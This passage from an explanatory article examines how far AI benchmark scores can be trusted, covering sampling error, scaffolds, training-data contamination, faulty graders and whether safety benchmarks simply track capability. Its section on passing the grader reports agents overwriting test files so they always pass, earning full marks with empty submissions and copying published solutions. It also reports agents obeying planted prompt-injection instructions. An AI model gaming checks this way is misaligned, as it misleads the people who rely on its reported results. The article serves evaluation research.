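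Independent runs that use one procedure for every model avoid this problem, and their results can be quite different from the developers' own. OpenAI reported 69.1% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI's *o3* lists 62%. The same page lists 61% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Anthropic had announced 70.3%. The choice of tasks may explain part of the o3 gap. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical difficulties, and Epoch AI's runs use 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. But even if o3 had failed all 23 tasks that OpenAI left out, it would have scored about 66%, so the rest of the gap must have another cause.

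Independent runs match developers' scores more closely on simpler tests. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own and found that most were close, with little sign of systematic exaggeration. It got 84% for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same as Google. It got 79% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 points below Gemini. Anthropic had reported 84.8%, slightly above Gemini, but that score used multiple attempts.

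A developer's own score can also change after publication. In the June edition of Google's report, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.0% on LiveCodeBench. A later edition gives 74.2% for the same model identifier. The problems in LiveCodeBench depend on the period the tester chooses, and the later edition specifies January to May 2025. Reproducing a score therefore requires the dates as well as the benchmark's name.

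### How much of a score is chance?

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions that its authors could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% interval is about two standard errors either way. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86.4% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, it is about 5 points either way. For a single run at 88% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it is about 12.

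Google's 88.0% on AIME cannot come from a single run, since 26 right answers out of 30 make 86.7% and 27 make 90%. Google says it averages several runs on small benchmarks, which reduces only part of the uncertainty. Suppose a model always solves 24 of the 30 problems and has a 40% chance on each of the other six. Its average is 88%, and luck on those six problems gives its score a standard deviation of 4 points from run to run. Averaging 16 runs cuts that to 1 point, but repeating the same exam doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which 30 problems were chosen. Even after endless runs, the interval would be about 9 points either way, compared with 12 for a single run. That remaining uncertainty matters to anyone who treats AIME as a measure of general mathematical ability, rather than of how the model does on this particular exam.

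Comparing two models question by question removes some of the remaining uncertainty, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. In Google's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads o3 on GPQA Diamond by 86.4% to 83.3%, or about 171 right answers to 165. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, that 3-point gap would have a margin of about 7 points either way. But they answered the same set, so the gap comes only from questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If Gemini alone was right on 12 questions and o3 alone on 6, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, and the lead could still be due to chance. The lead would probably not be due to chance if Gemini alone was right on 6 and o3 alone on none. Developers rarely publish results for each question, so readers usually can't make this comparison.

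*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 330 materials research problems and compared their scores using paired tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, with an interval from 48.9% to 58.4%. It was significantly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 47.6%, although separate intervals for the two scores would overlap. GPT-6 Sol scored 51.4%, which was not significantly different from either. A leaderboard would show the three as first, second and third, but only Astra's lead over DeepSeek was statistically significant.

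Agents are less consistent than models answering exam questions, perhaps because one early decision can affect everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The single-attempt score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, so two single-run scores need to differ by more than 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Many announced improvements are smaller than that, and Gemini's possible 4.2-point loss between March and June is close to that threshold.

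More runs and paired tests do not correct for differences in settings. If one model has a better scaffold, a thousand runs will precisely measure the combined performance of the model and its scaffold.

### Grok 3 and the 64 answers

In February 2025 xAI announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a week after the exam's problems came out. Grok 3 got this score using its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which takes a majority vote over 64 answers to each problem (*Grok 3 Beta*, 2025). With a single attempt, it scored 77.3%, the figure Google later used in its report.

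Data Phoenix reported that an OpenAI employee objected to xAI comparing its voted scores with o3-mini's 86.6% at high reasoning effort. Grok 3 mini, the smaller model, scored 90.8% with voting and 82% without. Both Grok models scored higher than o3-mini with voting but lower without it. The larger Grok model also outscored the smaller one with voting but fell behind it on single attempts.

xAI had stated the setting in its text, so it did not hide it. Nor did Grok 3 mini depend on voting everywhere. *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes that in its usual mode it beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. But the complaint about AIME 2025 was correct, and it also applies to the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which on single attempts was nearly three problems ahead of Grok 3, not two behind. With only 30 problems, even that lead is not certain, but there was no good evidence that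 Grok 3 was the better mathematician.

### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, when most other models solved about 2% of FrontierMath, OpenAI said o3 had solved more than 25%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

Epoch AI, which had not taken part in OpenAI's test, suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems. OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The different problem set does not seem to explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems. If the larger set still contained all of these, solving only those 45 would give 15.5%, but Epoch AI measured about 10%.

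Computing power was very likely part of the reason. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The version of o3 that OpenAI released was also different from the one tested in December. It was tuned for chat and products and ran with less computing power. Epoch AI's settings may also have lowered the score, since its token budget at the time was a tenth of the later one.

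o3-mini's FrontierMath score also differed between set-ups. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* contrasts OpenAI's figure of over 32%, for a model prompted to use Python, with the 11% that Epoch AI measured using its own scaffold. Sampling error here is far too small to explain a two- or threefold difference between a developer's best set-up and an outsider's ordinary one.

The two o3 figures measure different things, and neither is wrong. The 25% showed what OpenAI could get from an unreleased model at great expense, and the 10% was a better guide to what customers would get. Readers in December had only the higher figure. They also learned only that month that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Both figures come from an early version of the test. Epoch AI released a new version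 in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro at the Mathematical Olympiad

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an even wider range of results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that has six problems worth seven points each and requires full proofs. MathArena, a project that tests models on newly released contests, gave the model about 13 points out of 42 (31%), below the 19 required for a bronze medal.

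MathArena recorded the low score even though it had the model write 32 proofs for each problem and then choose one by comparing them in pairs. Shortly afterwards, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that the same model could solve five of the six problems. Full marks on five problems make 35 points, the gold medal threshold that year.

Huang and Yang used a scaffold that made the model check its own work. Gemini wrote a proof, tried to improve it, and then received new instructions to look for errors and gaps as a strict examiner would. It revised the proof and repeated the cycle until the proof passed several checks in a row. In the first version of their paper, they also gave the model small hints that contestants do not get, suggesting induction for one problem and coordinate geometry for another.

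Different people marked the proofs in the two tests, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the difference between about two problems' worth of points and five is too large for marking alone to explain. Choosing among 32 finished proofs helps only if one of them is already correct, whereas a model that finds a gap and repairs it can reach a proof that it would almost never write in one attempt. MathArena's 31% was far below the limit of what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do, as the other test showed within days without any change to the model by Google.

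### Pokémon, scaffolds and servers

The scaffold can help more when a task has more steps. On 28 March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played the 1996 game *Pokémon Blue*. It finished the game after 813 hours. A second run, which began on 22 May, took 406.5 hours, half as long.

The difference between the two runs does not measure the model's progress. According to Google's report, Zhang was still building the scaffold during the first run and changed it whenever the model got stuck. The second run used the finished scaffold throughout, and the May preview of the model instead of the March version. With one run of each, nobody can separate the effect of the new model from that of the better scaffold, or either from luck.

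The scaffold helped Gemini a good deal. Gemini had trouble reading the game's screen, so the scaffold gave it information from the game's memory as text. The scaffold also let the model call on two specially prompted copies of itself, one to find routes through mazes, some of which were 150 moves long, and the other to solve boulder puzzles. The wording of the prompt may also have helped. In the second run, Zhang told the model to act like someone who had never played the game, which plausibly reduced the number of false "facts" it recalled about the game.

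Researchers have since paid more attention to the computers that agents work on. An agent that writes and runs programs needs enough memory, processor time and total time, or it will fail the task whatever it does. This was a problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Snorkel AI describes eight of its tasks with limits so tight that even the authors' own solutions could not finish reliably. The organisers later ran every task with far more resources than it needed, and used the results to find limits that do not affect the final scores. They report that version 4.0 therefore has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

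An open-weight model's score can also depend on which company hosts it, since many companies may sell access to the same model. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short or returned empty ones. One ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high. The software interface can matter even more. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer service tasks, between its own interface and the standard one that most testers use. Such faults affect new models most, at the time when people want to know how they rank.

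Many independent testers now run every model in the same scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes doing this for SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, the organisers of SWE-bench tested the current models with one small agent, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed results that did not come from the models' developers. By September, the top three models on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, all with the same agent. First and third place were four tasks apart out of 500, which is too small a gap to show which of the three is best, even with identical settings.

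Using a standard scaffold for every model makes a comparison fairer, but it may suit some models better than others and usually gets less out of a model than a scaffold designed for it. Epoch AI therefore recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to find out what the best models can do. A standard scaffold is usually enough for a buyer choosing between two models. Testing whether a model could help with an attack requires the stronger scaffold, because an attacker has no reason to use the standard one.

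## Can a model score well without having the ability?

A tester can disclose every test setting and still publish a misleading score. The model may have seen the answers during training, the answer key may be wrong, or an agent may have found a way to pass the automated grading without doing the task.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" in a language model can't be observed directly either. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. About a fifth of the benchmark papers did not define the ability they tested, and 47.8% of the definitions in the rest were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete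 real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

Many of those benchmarks are obscure, and pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. But well-known tests have similar problems. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which organised Humanity's Last Exam, write in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show an ability to do research. Mathematics also makes up 41% of the exam, which its name doesn't indicate.

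### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without dishonesty, because developers train models on huge collections of web pages and public code, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the solutions. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because each task comes from a public project whose programmers had already fixed the fault. The fix is in the project's history, and the release notes may describe it too.

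Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists three methods of filtering test questions out of the training data. Google had already used the first, word-sequence matching, for Gemini 1.5. It finds runs of words that a training document shares with a test question, so it catches copies but can miss a paraphrase or a translation. For Gemini 2.5, Google added matching by meaning. Filters of this kind usually turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and remove documents whose lists are too close to a test question's. Google also added model-based filtering, in which a language model typically judges whether a document leaks a test question. Strict filters can also remove useful documents, since a good textbook page can look a lot like an exam question on the same topic. Google calls leaks "a persistent challenge".

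New questions provide a check that doesn't rely on the filters. Google's main training data for Gemini 2.5 end in January 2025. The AIME 2024 problems had been public for months by then, but the AIME 2025 problems only came out in February. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly lower on the newer problems, by less than two problems in thirty. Leaked answers, a harder paper or chance could each explain that difference. If the model had mostly been reproducing memorized solutions, its score on the new paper should have been far lower. The check is imperfect because later stages of training can use more recent data and a new problem may closely resemble an old one.

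Hidden questions are another check. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam keep a private set so they can see whether a model does suspiciously better on the public questions. They list Gemini 2.5 Pro separately from older models in their results because its developer had access to the public set. Google has its own private test, HiddenMath, but outsiders cannot inspect it, and Google can run it as often as it likes while developing a model. It therefore protects against leaked questions better than against tuning to the test.

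OpenAI looked for contamination more directly in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task. GPT-5 received the task's description and official fix, and had 15 turns to get the other model to recall details. One judge model rated how much the questioned model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer.

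In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all memorised some of the tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem and the repair. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its result for a later Google model suggests that Google's filters do not catch everything. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorised, so the experiment does not show how many points contamination added to their scores.

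### Wrong answers and faulty graders

OpenAI also found that many of the benchmark's tests were faulty. It audited the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the model had no way to infer. In one task, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for work beyond what the description asks for. One task describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two other faults that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

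The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the full share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the easier tasks. If models could pass none of the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be about 84%. But the best model on Vals AI's list in September 2026 scored 97.0%, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps the engineers overestimated the difficulty, or newer models are better at guessing what the tests require. Memorised solutions would also produce this score. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI has stopped reporting it and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing for leaks found fewer and milder ones.

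Humanity's Last Exam has many errors partly because of how its organisers chose the questions. They sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it, and a question with a wrong official answer almost always passes that filter. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers, and that the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter then leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21% before human review begins.

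The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to check every answer fully. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later audited the biology and chemistry questions and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In the organisers' own check of a similar set of questions, experts disputed about 18% of the answers. FutureHouse criticised one question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but scientists have made only five atoms of it, and it is probably a solid.

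*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked each problem and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable. The researchers left 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. The repaired and unsettled questions make up 73% of the exam, but not all of them were wrong, because some repairs changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scoring.

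The researchers then compared eight models on the text-only questions of both versions. Their main results cover seven of them.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

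All seven models gained between about 8 and 12 points, and their order stayed the same apart from one broken tie. But Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5, and its lead over DeepSeek shrank from over 15 to under 12. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but there is no sign that the corrections favoured Qwen3-Max, which gained less than most of its rivals.

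### Passing the grader without doing the task

Agents can run programs and change files, so they have more ways to score points than a model answering exam questions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding flaws in agent benchmarks. Its two main requirements are that an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and that the grader should pass an agent only if it has completed the task (outcome validity). Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

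In the airline part of tau-bench, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should refuse these tasks, so the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of them and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

In SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files with tests that always pass. The grader for CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications, looked for a certain command in the database's log, even if the command had not run. According to Zhu and colleagues, this mistake inflated the success rate by 32.5 points. Other faults lower scores. OSWorld uses live websites for some of its tasks, and 13 of the 46 problems in its browser section stopped working after those sites changed.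 This made one agent's score in that section 28 points too low.

Most of these examples show how an agent could earn undeserved credit. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents did in 2,385 recorded runs on 15 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 served as the judge, and it counted a run as misleading only if it found both a shortcut in the benchmark and evidence that the result had earned undeserved credit, normally because the agent had used the shortcut.

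The judge flagged 331 of 494 successful runs (67%) on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, mostly because the agents had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. It flagged the same share on AutoLab, 24 of 36 runs. It flagged only 76 of 1,855 runs (4%) on all the other benchmarks together, even though the researchers had picked some of those runs because they already looked suspicious.

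The judge made mistakes, and probably missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported. In a sample that people had labelled, it missed 9 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions. Five sets of runs had no flagged cases, and four of those came from internal test suites at Tencent, where several of the researchers work. There may be an innocent reason for this, since an agent can't look up unpublished answers.

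Shao and colleagues measure the size of the distortion as

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

On a scale from 0 to 1, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 in the five cases where the researchers had a suitable comparison. The 1.00 came from an empty submission that received full marks. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, while the rest averaged 0.403. The researchers constructed one of the five cases themselves, so these figures show how large the effect can be but are weak evidence of its typical size.

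A good scientist would also look up a paper. The Frontier Science scores are reasonable evidence that an agent can find and use published research, but poor evidence that it can work out the answer itself. Rewriting the test files is harder to excuse, and how often a model does that when it has the chance depends on its propensity as well as its ability.

### Choosing which results to publish

Developers choose which benchmarks to include in an announcement. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and each scores higher on ten by luck. Either developer could publish only the ten where its model scored higher and appear to lead on everything, even though every published score is accurate. Picking the best of several private variants on Arena works in much the same way.

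Google did not go that far with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its technical report includes benchmarks on which the model trails, such as AIME 2025, where it scored 88.0% to OpenAI o4-mini's 92.7%. Google was selective in a milder way with SWE-bench Verified. The main text and bar chart give the higher, multiple-attempt score, while the single-attempt score appears only in the tables. A caption states the setting, but a reader who skims the report will remember the higher number.

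Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers leave out bad results, because they don't see the unpublished ones. Independent testers reduce the problem when they fix their list of benchmarks in advance and run every model on it. Dropping an old benchmark can also hide a weakness, even when the developer has good reasons. OpenAI has a strong case against SWE-bench Verified, but now that it has dropped the test, readers can't use OpenAI's own scores on it to compare its new models with its old ones.

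### When models solve nearly everything

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, when the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created a harder exam. FrontierMath Tier 4 was later saturated too. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

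Epoch AI corrected 42% of the problems in June 2026, between the two scores, so the scores come from slightly different tests. Even if all of those problems had been unsolvable before, correcting them would explain less than half of the rise.

A later model can beat 97.6% by at most 2.4 points, or about one problem, however much better it is at mathematics. Faulty questions also distort results most when scores are this high. Once models can solve nearly all the sound questions, most of their remaining failures may come from flaws in the benchmark, as OpenAI found among the tasks that o3 kept failing. A high score on a saturated benchmark is still good evidence that a model can solve problems of that kind, but it can't show which of the top models is best.

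### How much of the improvement was real?

Most of the improvement during this period was probably real, because it also appeared on tests whose answers were unlikely to have leaked. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 44.3% to 80.5% on the hard part of HiddenMath, Google's private test, and from 29.7% to 74.2% on LiveCodeBench problems from January to May 2025. Those are Google's own figures, but Huang and Yang's Olympiad result also came from new problems, although a scaffold and a few hints helped the model.

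Comparisons between rival models are much less reliable than the comparison between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same LiveCodeBench problems, o4-mini scored 75.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2%, o3 72.0% and a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 70.5%. If leaked answers in one developer's training data had added 5 points to its model's score, that model could have moved from third to first among these four. The same 5 points would explain only a small part of the 44.5 points Google gained between its two models.

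## Do safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability?

Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains over its predecessor were in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Developers also run safety benchmarks, which award points for behavior such as refusing a harmful request or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in an email. If scores on these tests simply rose with general capability, a developer could train a larger model and announce it as a safer one. Critics call that practice safetywashing, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which benchmarks make it possible. Researchers compare how different tests rank the same models to find out how common the problem is.

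### Comparing two rankings

Rank correlation measures how far two tests put models in the same order. The most common version, Spearman's, is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

The scores in the table come from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). GPQA serves as the measure of capability. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks, such as fraud, and the agent scores higher on safety the less of them it completes.

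| Model | GPQA | Rank | AgentHarm safety | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2% | 1 | 0.77 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% | 2 | 0.62 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3 | 0.61 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 4 | 0.47 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 5 | 0.89 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0, and capability and safety look unrelated. But with so few models, removing just one, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, raises the correlation to 1, because the other four are in the same order on both tests.

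Llama may also have ranked first because it is a weak model. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails. On InjecAgent, which Wang and colleagues also ran, Llama 3.1 8B gave valid output for only 116 of 300 items, so it may well have failed at some of AgentHarm's tasks too.

### Which safety scores follow capability?

Ren and colleagues first built a single measure of capability from the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU and several tests of mathematics and common sense. They put the benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, because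 models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
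| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Reads the answer from the text, even against a stereotype | +0.77 |
| Arena | Wins users' votes | +0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | +0.33 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to get round refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not fill a gap in the text with a stereotype | −0.37 |
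| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS tracks general capability more closely than one capability benchmark typically tracks another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training. Their study included Arena because some researchers treat users' preferences as a measure of alignment, or how well a model does what people want.

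The negative results have different explanations. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in which correct answers lower the safety score. A model that knows more biology gets more of the biology questions right, so its safety score falls almost by definition. WMDP measures capability about as directly as ETHICS does, but the capability it measures is dangerous. The sycophancy result is more surprising, because a model doesn't need to flatter people to answer questions well. However, that result comes from models released by 2024, and a developer could break the pattern by training against flattery.

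Whether a safety benchmark tracks capability can depend more on how it calculates its score than on its subject. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model gets 90% of questions right and always states 90% confidence, while another gets 60% right and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, which makes the more accurate model appear better calibrated. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy among language models. The correlation was only 0.20 for RMS calibration error, which does not reward accuracy itself.

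### Do safety tests agree with one another?

Tests that all measure refusal should rank models in roughly the same order, and they should agree with one another more than with tests of, say, privacy. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They then dropped four on which the best models barely differed from the middling ones and four on which results depended too much on the answer format, leaving 48.

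Scores on the capability tests were consistently correlated. Reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with knowledge tests as with other reasoning tests, which suggests that both mostly measure one general ability. The safety tests were much less consistent. Among tests of refusal, of bias and of detecting unsafe text, many pairs had correlations that were near zero or negative. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

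Averages could hide agreement on individual questions, so Desai and colleagues also tried to predict whether each model would get each question right. For every pair of tests, they compared predictions based on one ability per model with predictions based on a separate ability for each test. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When both tests covered the same concept, using separate abilities improved accuracy by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability tests and 0.032 for pairs of safety tests.

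The largest improvement, 0.062, was for refusal tests paired with over-refusal tests. Over-refusal tests ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and penalise a model for refusing. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests. This is a sign that the tests work, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks for refusal and none for over-refusal. Readers therefore need both scores to tell caution from good judgement.

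Other disagreements between tests are harder to defend. Tests with the same scoring format (multiple choice, an exact match with a stored answer, or marking by an AI judge) tended to rank models similarly even when they covered different concepts. In a statistical model that included both influences, a shared format had a weight of 0.275 and a shared concept 0.138. When the researchers distinguished only between tests with an AI judge and all the others, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which models write their own replies, so picking a safe reply from a list is probably a different skill from writing one.

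BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how a safety test can become a test of reasoning. A typical ambiguous question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reads carelessly, and both mistakes lower BBQ's accuracy score equally. Desai and colleagues found that this score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, with a difference in average correlation strength of 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23).

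The finding matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report with a new commercial model. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind, among others, for presenting results on BBQ's clear questions as a safety measure. BBQ includes those questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones. A higher score on the clear questions suggests better reading comprehension but is weak evidence of less bias.

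Safety tests of agents also give conflicting results. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test for indirect prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a target. The table shows the rates of unsafe results for six of the models, so lower is better.

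| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the twelve models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for last on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement among all four rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, and got 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the tests agreed no better than chance.

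That number probably overstates the disagreement. The calculation covered the eleven models with complete results, and ten of them had 0% on InjecAgent, so the InjecAgent ranking contained almost no information. The AgentDojo results are also odd, since every attack on Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini succeeded there and none did on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute this to capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones, and note that the ranking was similar across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a scoring error would also be similar everywhere. If the scale was reversed by mistake, for instance, correcting it would put Claude among the most resistant models and Grok among the least, much as on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. Grok's reversal in rank is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but Gemini's 6% on AgentHarm and 45% on ODCV-Bench don't depend on AgentDojo.

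### What a scoring rule can reward

R-Judge is a benchmark on which a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the unsafe records that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe. The program catches all of them, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of unsafe records, π = 301/571 = 0.527. Therefore

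F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.69

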